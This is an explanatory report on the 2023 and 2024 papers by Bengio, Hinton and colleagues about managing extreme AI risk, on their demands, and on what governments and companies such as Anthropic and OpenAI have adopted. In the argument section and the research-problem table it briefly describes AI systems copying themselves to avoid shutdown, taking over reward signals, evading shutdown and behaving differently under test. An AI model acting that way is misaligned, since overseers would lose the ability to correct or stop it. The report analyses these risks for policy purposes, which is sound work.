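# What senior AI scientists asked governments and companies to do about extreme AI risk, and what was adopted

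## What did the scientists ask for, and who were they?

Extreme AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a whole society: mass casualties, an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems, or, at worst, human extinction. In 2023 and 2024, a group of prominent computer scientists, with several legal scholars and social scientists, published two versions of a short paper on what governments and technology companies should do about it. The first, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (the 2023 paper), had 24 authors and came out on 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. The second, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (the 2024 paper), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, had 25 authors and appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before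 a second summit began in Seoul. Philip Torr, a co-author, wanted the Seoul summit to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments", according to the University of Oxford's press release for the 2024 paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

### The authors

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing head the list. All three hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics after both versions appeared. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Dawn Song, also of Berkeley, is the most-cited researcher in AI security. From outside computer science, the list includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics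 who died two months before the second version appeared. The only newcomer in 2024 was Trevor Darrell, another Berkeley computer scientist.

Four authors work in China: Yao, Lan Xue, Qiqi Gao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. Their participation is some evidence against the common objection that Western rules are pointless because nobody in China shares the worry, though all four are academics and none speaks for the Chinese government. No head of a leading AI company is on the list, but some authors have ties to industry. In the 2024 paper, Jeff Clune declares a post as adviser to Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan declares that she joined that company after the paper was written. Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driving systems.

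### The argument behind the demands

Companies are racing to build general-purpose AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and the scientists see no reason why progress should stop at human level. They ask leaders to take seriously that systems better than people in many critical domains could arrive within this decade or the next. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Someone could give it harmful goals on purpose, or training could instil them by accident. A capable system with such goals could then win people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers to avoid shutdown. Competition makes this worse, because a company or an army that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, according to the University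 of Oxford's release. The scientists therefore want preparation to start before the dangerous systems exist.

The demands rest mainly on two premises, that progress will be fast and that greater capability will not automatically bring safety. A reader who rejects the concern about AI systems escaping control still has some reason to accept several of the demands, since the scientists also worry about people using AI for cybercrime or biological weapons.

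They want regulators to focus on frontier AI, the few most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which companies train on supercomputers costing around a billion dollars. Small and predictable models, and low-risk academic research, should be spared heavy paperwork. Frontier models should face the strictest measures if they show red-line capabilities, which are abilities named in advance. The 2023 paper's examples of dangerous capabilities are self-replication without human help, breaking into computer systems, and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. The 2024 list adds large-scale persuasion and the development of weapons.

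### The demands, line by line

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Outside testers may get only the access a customer has, which lets them type inputs and read outputs, or white-box access, which also lets them examine the model's internal workings. Fine-tuning access lets them train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. An if-then commitment is a company's promise to take stated safety measures if one of its models is found to have a stated red-line capability.

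The papers bind nobody, but the authors chose their verbs with some care, and the force of a demand depends on them.

| Demand | Addressee and force | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at least a third of the AI research and development budget on safety and ethical use | Major technology companies and public funders; a direct call | Yes | Yes; governments could also offer prizes and advance purchase commitments |
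| Build expert oversight bodies that can act fast and help broker international agreements | Governments; an urgent need | Yes | Yes, with far greater funding than almost any existing plan |
| Require model registration and incident reports, protect whistleblowers, monitor model development and supercomputer use | Regulators; "should" | Yes | Yes; registration also covers datasets and runs through a system's whole life |
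| Open models to dangerous-capability evaluations | Regulators; a need in 2023, "should require" in 2024 | Regulators get access before deployment | External auditors get on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of development |
| Match safety rules to capability | Regulators; "should" in 2023, a need in 2024 | National and international standards that depend on what a model can do | Policies that trigger automatically at capability milestones |
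| Make a safety case | Frontier developers, with governments setting the limits; "should" | Absent | Yes |
| Answer in law for harms that a company could reasonably foresee and prevent | Regulators, acting on developers and owners; "should" | Yes | Yes, including foreseeable harm from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour the company cannot predict |
| Publish detailed if-then commitments and let outsiders scrutinise them | Major AI companies; promptly, until regulation is ready | Yes | Yes; regulators should use the best ones to inform rules for everyone |
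| License development, stop it, control access, require security against state-level hackers | Governments; "must be prepared to" | License and pause development | License, halt development and deployment, restrict AI autonomy in key social roles |

The last row differs from the others because it concerns being ready to act later. Licensing here means a legal rule that forbids anyone to develop or release certain systems without the government's prior permission. Neither version of the paper calls for licensing the models of 2023 or 2024. Both reserve licensing and halting for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as ones that could circumvent human control, and the 2024 version adds that governments should build the capacity to do these things now. A country with no licensing scheme has therefore not necessarily rejected the scientists' request, but a country with no legal means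 of setting one up quickly has not met it. Neither version specifies how capable a system must be before governments should act, which is a real gap, and whether licensing is a good policy is a separate dispute.

Newspaper summaries tend to omit such distinctions. On the day the 2023 paper appeared, Insurance Journal quoted a sentence saying governments should "mandate that companies are legally liable" for foreseeable harms. The paper itself calls for regulators to hold "frontier AI developers and owners" accountable. That wording covers owners as well as the companies that build the models, and it does not specify a legal instrument.

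### What changed between the versions

Between October 2023 and May 2024, governments met at Bletchley Park and began setting up institutes to test AI. The authors thought this response was far too small, and most of their additions address weaknesses they saw in it.

One request was for more funding for AI oversight. The US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, according to a University of Oxford release. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FDA oversees a very wide range of products already on sale, but it shows the funding gap between a testing team and a regulator.

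The automatic triggers respond to disagreement about timing. Legislators who doubt that powerful AI is near will not pass strict rules for it today, but they might pass a law that imposes strict rules only once a model reaches a defined milestone and relaxes if progress slows. This is clever politically, but it depends heavily on someone being able to tell reliably when a model has reached the milestone.

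The 2023 paper proposed that regulators examine and test finished models before release. By 2024 the scientists doubted that this would be enough, because tests can miss dangerous abilities and governments may not acquire the expertise to run them well. They therefore asked for auditors to have deeper and earlier access, and for developers to make a safety case, which means giving positive reasons for thinking a model is safe. This moves the burden of proof onto the developer, as in aviation, whereas the 2023 plan treated a model as acceptable unless a tester found a problem. I think the only larger change in the revision is to the halting power in the last row, which grew from pausing development to halting deployment as well.

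### Earlier appeals, and the Ditchley statement

Two famous appeals came before the 2023 paper. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures. People remember the letter for the pause, but it also lists seven things that AI governance should include, among them dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, liability, and public money for safety research. Most of the seven also appear in the 2023 paper. The letter does not specify what share of budgets should go to safety research, what access auditors should get, or which capabilities should count as dangerous.

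The second appeal was a single 22-word sentence, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) of 30 May, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Song signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not. The sentence contains no policy, which probably helps explain why the heads of three AI companies signed it. The 2023 paper, which soon followed, asked those companies for a third of their research budgets.

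A statement more closely related to the papers came from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting, and the non-profit FAR AI ran it with two partners, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Nineteen people signed the statement, including six who co-wrote the 2023 paper. Hinton did not sign it. In *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' own list of participants, his name appears only under the later Beijing and Venice statements.

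The text, printed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), is stricter than the 2023 paper on nearly every point the two share:

- **Spending.** Leading developers should commit at least one third of their AI research and development to "AI safety", a narrower heading than the paper's "safety and ethical use". Government agencies should fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".
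- **Registration.** This should be mandatory for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, open-source copies and derivatives included. Read literally, that takes in someone who merely runs a downloaded copy. The paper asks only for model registration.
- **Shutdown.** A system that crosses a red line should face immediate termination, along with all its copies.

The Ditchley signatories also wanted developers to show regulators, during training and again before deployment, that their most advanced systems would not cross the red lines. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as the *Science* article also proposed seven months later. The statement's English text has developers demonstrate compliance "to regulators' satisfaction". The Chinese text goes further and says they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which comes close to a licence.

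### Whose consensus?

Both versions have been called a "consensus paper". The phrase appears in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice of the first version, and Russell repeated it in 2024. The consensus is among the authors. Nobody polled the field, and people who thought the risk exaggerated had no reason to join. The authors also differ in emphasis. Torr expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms if people are careful, and he names totalitarian control as one of his biggest immediate worries. Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg wants more AI research and a low barrier to entry for work on less capable open-source systems.

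The survey of other AI researchers most favourable to these scientists is Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It ran in October 2023, the month of the first paper, and 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part, a response rate of 15%. Of the 1,329 who were asked, 70% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. The median respondent put a 5% probability on extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% put at least 10% on them.

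An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), similarly found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority. These findings don't show support for the one-third demand, because "more" could mean 3% of a budget or 40%. Grace and colleagues also found that 55% of 671 respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Jan Brauner co-wrote this survey and both papers, though the survey team tried to limit bias by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in its invitations.

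*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different picture. In mid-2024, the team at University College London wrote to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4% of the number invited. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which appears to include every survey that was started. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and 87% of respondents thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks. The team criticises the other survey for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for probabilities of extinction.

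That criticism has some merit, since Grace and colleagues found that the wording of their forecasting questions shifted the answers a good deal. But the two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still name fraud or unemployment when allowed only one worry. The London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is good evidence that most researchers do not put extinction first, but only weak evidence that they dismiss it. Two thirds of its respondents wanted the makers of AI systems to answer for what their products do, which is close to the two papers' position on accountability.

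The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a smaller poll of 475 people that is relevant to the assumption that AI will progress quickly. Two thirds of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, and about a fifth were students (AAAI 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in every area. Even so, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing general intelligence directly. All these answers predate the AI systems of late 2025 and 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

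The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist when both papers came out. He argues that language models don't understand the physical world or plan well enough to reach human-level intelligence, so rules for superhuman AI would govern a machine nobody knows how to design. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and says engineers will choose AI systems' objectives and build in guardrails. He warns that regulating research, as opposed to products, would entrench the largest companies and hinder open-source work.

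The first claim was easier to defend in 2023 than it is at the end of 2026. The second matters most, because the loss-of-control argument mostly fails if engineers can reliably choose a system's goals, and LeCun's reassurance has no basis if they can't. Neither claim addresses deliberate misuse of AI. The authors partly accept the warning about big companies, which is why they exempt small models.

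Some of the disagreement may be due to what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, or because people who already worry have more reason to study it.

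### Five grades of adoption

Governments and companies can respond to a demand with very different degrees of force, and announcements often blur them. Five grades of adoption status keep them apart:

1. **Law in force:** a legal duty applies today, and breaking it has legal consequences.
2. **Law enacted but not yet in force:** the legislature has finished its work, but the duty starts on a later date, which lawmakers can still postpone.
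3. **Bill or draft:** a text exists and binds nobody.
4. **Voluntary pledge:** a company or government has promised something in public and can withdraw the promise without breaking any law.
5. **Nothing:** no measure of any of these kinds exists.

The outcome of the Bletchley summit's session on testing, recorded in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), belongs in the fourth grade. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, endorsed it, but it created no legal duty. China, home to four of the papers' authors, was not among the countries that endorsed it.

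A grade measures how binding a step is, not how much of the demand it meets. For example, a law in force that requires developers to describe their own safety tests gets the top grade, even though it falls well short of giving outside auditors white-box access.

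## Should a third of AI research money go to safety, and does it?

The one-third demand is the only request in either paper that includes a number, so it should be the easiest to check. Bengio and colleagues want public funders and the big technology companies to "allocate at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of open research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". Some press summaries misreported this as a third of the whole budget, which is a much bigger sum for a company that also pays for sales staff, lawyers and the servers its customers use.

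In the same sentence they describe the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more. But a developer could meet the demand by spending a third on safety and still spend the other two thirds, twice as much, on capabilities. The two amounts match only if the last third goes to neither, for instance to fitting existing models into products.

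The scientists also don't say whether the share applies every year, how to price a company's use of its own computers, or who would check.

### What counts as safety

The amount spent on safety depends heavily on which research counts as safety research. The 2024 paper gives two lists of research problems, with nine problems in total. Building reliably safe AI requires breakthroughs on the first five. Progress on the other four would help governments fit their rules to the risk, or limit the damage when safety work and rules both fail. The last column below applies the narrower test of whether the work bears directly on people's ability to control very capable systems.

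| Research problem | What it involves | Safety on a narrow count? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and honesty | Catching systems that exploit weak checks, for example with false but convincing answers | Yes |
| Robustness | Making behaviour predictable in new situations | Partly |
| Interpretability and transparency | Understanding a model's inner workings, where developers now rely on trial and error | Yes |
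| Inclusive AI development | Reducing bias and taking in the values of the many populations that AI affects | No |
| Emerging challenges | Failures known only from theory or the laboratory, such as a system taking over its own reward signal or getting round its shutdown mechanism | Yes |
| Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | Bringing out hazardous abilities in tests, and predicting them before training | Yes |
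| Evaluation of alignment | Finding out whether a system is inclined to use such abilities, even if it behaves differently under test | Yes |
| Risk assessment | Estimating harm in a real society, with all its weak points | Partly |
| Resilience | Detecting and blocking AI-enabled influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks | No |

A hypothetical company with an R&D budget of $1 billion might spend $40 million on the five problems marked "yes", $160 million on making its models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, $100 million on defences against hackers and fraudsters, and $40 million on bias and studies of social risk. Its safety share would be 4% on the narrow count but 34% on the paper's own lists, which is enough to meet the demand for a third.

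Most of the gap in this example comes from robustness, which the company would probably have funded anyway because customers dislike unreliable products. Nobody has lied or moved any money. The total could rise further if "ethical use" were taken to include privacy research or the design of content rules.

The authors justify the broad heading by arguing that present and future harms often have similar mechanisms and remedies, so money spent on one helps with the other. A broad heading also makes it easier for 25 people with different worries to sign. But it makes the one-third figure much less demanding, because companies can count more of the work they already do. The Ditchley statement's narrower heading is harder to satisfy with existing work, though its signatories didn't define "AI safety" either.

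### What a third would cost Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is about the easiest company to judge, since it does little besides build and sell AI. Large conglomerates such as Alphabet are harder. Alphabet reported about $49 billion of R&D for 2024 without separating out AI, so outsiders can't calculate a third of its AI spending. Anthropic's finances became public on 26 October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public.

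Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, according to a chart caption in the trade magazine *Research & Development World*, published with Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). A caption is thin support for so central a figure, but the figure is consistent with the company's known totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months. Operating expenses were therefore about $16.98 billion, of which R&D would be about 57%.

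| Base, first half of 2026 | Amount | One third |
|---|---|---|
| R&D, the base the scientists chose | $9.74 billion | $3.25 billion |
| All operating expenses, the base in some press summaries | about $16.98 billion | $5.66 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.945 billion | $2.98 billion |

The R&D and computing rows overlap. Together they total $18.7 billion, which is more than the company's entire operating expenses, so at least $1.7 billion of computing must be counted in R&D. The overlap is probably much larger, because R&D includes the computing used to train new models, though not the computing used to run finished ones for customers. A safety team with a third of the researchers but very little of the computing would therefore get well under a third of the budget.

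The required sum also grows quickly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. About $2 billion of the third-quarter total was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. If R&D kept its 57% share of the rest, a third of R&D spending would have been roughly $3 billion for those three months, nearly as much as for the six months before. The matched donations would not count towards that third, even where employees gave to safety research groups, because a gift to charity is not R&D.

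Neither Nolan nor EconoTimes reports how much of this Anthropic already spends on safety. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D cost but not to split it by purpose. Anthropic publishes a good deal of safety research, so the share is clearly not zero, but these totals are consistent with either 3% or 30%.

A share prospectus may be a poor place to look for this figure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's filing line by line, thinks the company is downplaying "their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal business (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic has a reason not to advertise to investors what proportion of its research money goes to safety, even if it is high.

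Anthropic could afford to spend a third of its AI research money on safety. Nolan puts its liquidity at $146.6 billion at the end of September, and the third would come out of what the company already spends on research. But it would have to cut capabilities research, and that would hurt. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

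### What the field gets now

Company accounts don't show how much research money goes to safety, so most estimates of the safety effort rely on things that are easier to count, such as publications. Bengio and colleagues cite a figure of 1–3% of publications. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used software to sort a large database of research articles by subject. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), its report, found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or about 2% of all AI research.

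A publication count is a weak proxy for a budget. Each paper counts the same, whether it took one student and a laptop or fifty engineers and a month on a supercomputer. Companies also don't publish some of their safety work or most of the capabilities work that earns them money, so the published share could be too high or too low. The count also depends on the definition of safety given to the software, which brings back the problem of definition. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but safety is probably a small part of the field, because only a very large error could account for the gap between 2% and 33%.

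In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams reviewed the research that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers on making AI systems safer. That is not many for three of the best-funded research organisations in the world, although a single paper may represent a large project.

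Another approach is to count people. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese listed organisations working on AI safety and estimated their full-time staff. The worldwide total was about 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. His list probably misses university researchers who work on safety part of the time, and it covers safety only in the narrow sense, which excludes bias and everyday reliability.

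Charities pay for much of the safety research done outside companies. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, by McAleese's estimate. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to grant around $40 million over five months. In October 2025 OpenAI's non-profit foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", without giving a timetable or a split between the two.

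Public research grants are of the same order of magnitude as charitable ones, or smaller. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme on mathematical guarantees of AI safety. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million alignment fund in July 2025, with contributions from companies and charities.

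These sums look small compared with what the scientists asked for. The US government was spending well over $1.5 billion a year on civilian AI research in the mid-2020s, a third of which would be more than $500 million. At its spending rate for the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone would have to put about $18 million a day into safety, matching the National Science Foundation's whole programme in little more than a day.

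The broad definition raises the safety share of public funders the most. The same foundation ran another programme of about $20 million, jointly with Amazon, on fairness in AI, which counts as safety under the broad definition's "inclusive AI development" but not under the narrow definition. Universities do a lot of research on bias, privacy and reliability, and a funder that counted all of it might put its safety share well over 10%. No public funder is known to have calculated its share in the terms the scientists set.

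### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI has come closer to such a promise than any other leading developer. On 5 July 2023, before either paper appeared, it announced a "Superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much cleverer than people, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

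Those last words fixed the amount at its summer 2023 level, while OpenAI kept buying compute. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Suppose the pledge equalled 20% of one year's spending. The same amount would be under 7% of the next year's spending, about 2% of the third year's, and below 1% of the fourth year's, or about 0.5% of the four-year total. The real share could have been higher, since "secured" may have covered contracts for chips that had yet to arrive, and a dollar buys more computing each year. Still, the pledge was a fifth of a fixed stock, whereas a third of a budget grows with the budget.

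OpenAI doesn't appear to have delivered even that. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and had watched safety take "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. The week the *Science* article was published, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of general AI there had left.

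After a group of US senators asked about the promise, Sam Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This appears more generous than the original promise because it is no longer limited to computing resources "secured to date". But the original was made to a single research team with a defined problem, while the new version covers anything the company calls a safety effort, which might include filters that screen customers' requests or routine tests of a new product. OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would let anyone check either version.

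The pledge did not require the company to report the share of its computing that went to safety, and it set no penalty for falling short. The company could have measured that share precisely, because a computing cluster logs which group ran each job and for how long.

### Is a third the right amount?

Bengio and colleagues do not derive the one-third figure. The right share is the one at which moving another dollar between safety and capabilities, in either direction, would do no good. To calculate it, they would need to know how much an extra million dollars of safety research reduces the chance of disaster, how quickly that effect shrinks as spending rises, and what society loses when that money doesn't go to capabilities. Nobody has credible estimates of those quantities, and Bengio and colleagues admit they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

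Many long-lasting targets are just as weakly justified. Rich countries' promise to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, for example, has been useful mainly for embarrassing governments that miss it. A round number is enough for that purpose if spending clearly needs to rise. With safety's share at 2%, the case for spending more is strong on almost any view that takes the risk seriously, but neither paper contains an argument for going from 15% to 33%.

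A harder problem is that companies can change what they label as safety research. They can also shrink the R&D budget, and with it the third meant for safety, by booking work on stronger models as product development or as the cost of serving customers.

Relabelling can even happen in good faith. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues used standard ability tests to give each of a large set of language models a single score for general capability, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests followed that score. Results on some widely used safety tests, including ones for truthfulness and moral judgement, followed it closely, so a developer who simply trained a bigger model would seem to have made progress on safety. Results on tests of whether a model flatters its user or holds dangerous knowledge did not improve with general capability, and some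 got worse.

This suggests a better test, which would count only research on problems that greater capability won't solve by itself. The authors give a similar reason for wanting dedicated work. They think the challenges on their lists are unlikely to go away as systems improve, though they concede that some aspects of robustness get better with size. The test would exclude a good part of the invented company's $160 million.

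Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike, developed it in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Five years later it helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race that worries the scientists.

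Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that others would have developed the method soon anyway, and that safety researchers needed it as a base for harder problems. His first point is plausible, since companies had good reason to want models that follow instructions. But that point also weakens the case for counting such work towards a quota, because a quota is meant to fund research that the market would neglect. Interpretability and alignment evaluation look like better candidates, though both can have commercial benefits.

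Safety research would need time to absorb a third of AI research money. At the rate of early 2026, a third of Anthropic's R&D spending alone is about $6.5 billion a year, or nearly $11 million for each of the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count. No field can add trained people fast enough to match such a sudden increase in funding without a fall in quality. But people aren't the main expense in modern AI research, and safety researchers can use very large amounts of computing. They can train models with planted flaws to see whether their methods find them, repeat experiments at the scale of the newest systems, or run AI agents as research assistants. Leike's team wanted more chips than it got. For a frontier developer, the field's limited capacity is therefore a stronger argument for increasing safety spending over several years than for rejecting the goal.

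Public funders have less computing to hand out, and for them the 2024 version suggests prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product at a set price if somebody invents one that meets a stated standard. Donors used this method to bring pneumonia vaccines to poor countries. The government pays nothing if nobody succeeds, so it doesn't need to guess how much money the field can absorb. But a standard is harder to set for AI safety than for vaccines, because there is no agreed test for whether a model is honest when nobody is checking. A buyer could start with narrower goods, such as a tool that reliably finds hidden behaviours that an independent team has planted in a model.

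Competition is still an obstacle, because a developer that moves a third of its research away from capabilities while its rivals do not will fall behind, and its safer systems may then matter less. The scientists describe this problem, and Mowshowitz sees it in Anthropic's filing, which he reads as showing that the company is unwilling to slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. Yet the scientists' one-third demand applies to each company on its own. It would make more sense as a rule for all frontier developers at once, so that none loses ground to another.

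### Has anyone adopted it?

No government, public funder or major AI company is known to have adopted the one-third ratio, or any other legal minimum for safety research. On the five-grade scale, the demand gets "nothing" almost everywhere. OpenAI's 20% is a voluntary pledge of computing power rather than research money. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' interests against its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", but this doesn't require it to spend a set percentage on safety research.

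The best-known laws on frontier AI, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, require developers to assess risks, describe their precautions and report serious incidents, but don't regulate their research budgets. Legislators have some reason to prefer this approach, since a company could spend a third of its budget on safety research and still release a dangerous model. The scientists argue for spending because evaluations and safety cases depend on methods that don't exist yet, and somebody has to pay to invent them.

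Some other industries have mandatory spending minimums. American health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of their premium income, depending on the market, on medical care and improving its quality, or refund the shortfall to customers. The rule works because regulators defined at length what counts, and they have had to tighten those definitions as insurers tried to book overheads as quality improvement. Since 2014, India has required its larger companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna, 2018) found that firms that had been spending less than 2% raised their spending, while large firms that had been spending more cut back.

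An AI law that set a minimum share for safety research would face both problems, with a vaguer definition than either of those. Disclosure would be an easier start. A government could require each frontier developer to report its research spending and computing hours under the nine headings in the 2024 paper, and have an auditor check how they were classified. Anthropic already produces audited accounts for its share sale, so the additional work would be modest. Investors, employees and legislators could then see for the first time whether safety's share is nearer 3% or 30%.

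## What are if-then commitments, and have companies kept them?

Safety research takes years to produce results, while companies release new models every few months. As an interim measure, Bengio and colleagues asked the major AI companies to make if-then commitments, which are promises to take particular precautions if a model has a particular dangerous ability. Most leading developers have since published such commitments. They have generally kept commitments to add safeguards to a product, but have weakened or avoided those that could force them to stop building more powerful models.

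### How a commitment works

A complete commitment has four parts. The company names a red-line capability, then picks a test and a warning level somewhat below the red line. It lists the safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches the warning level. Finally, it says what it will do if those safeguards aren't ready, which usually means holding the model back or pausing work on stronger ones. Without that last part, a company can reach its red line unprepared and carry on.

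Help with biological weapons is the best-developed case. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets the red line at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

Nobody can safely test for this directly, so Anthropic tests indirectly. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with the model's help as well. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but close enough that the company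 could not rule out that the model had crossed the red line, so it switched on the safeguards.

Anthropic calls those safeguards ASL-3 protections. They include classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' questions and Claude's answers. Anthropic also exempts vetted researchers from the classifiers, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards), and protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Until February 2026, the company also promised to pause if it could not meet its required standard. It now says it expects to meet the standard continuously but can't guarantee it.

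The space between the warning level and the red line matters because tests can't reliably show that a model lacks an ability. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted large safety margins. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to test again whenever a model's "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, rose fourfold, and to leave a sixfold buffer below the red line.

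In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed sixfold buffer with a requirement to show that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways in which the company fell short of its own rules in the first year. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, the most precise safety margin in its policy, because its methods could not give a confident estimate. Anthropic judged the risk from all four lapses to be minimal, and it deserves some credit for publishing them.

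### A bridge to regulation

The scientists wanted these commitments to fill the gap until regulation was ready, since a company can adopt a policy in weeks and a law can take years. They asked for the commitments to be "detailed and independently scrutinized". If a promise is vague, nobody can show that the company broke it, and without outside scrutiny the same company designs the test, interprets the result and decides whether to act on it. Basing later rules on the best commitments would also reward cautious companies, because their competitors would eventually have to take the same precautions.

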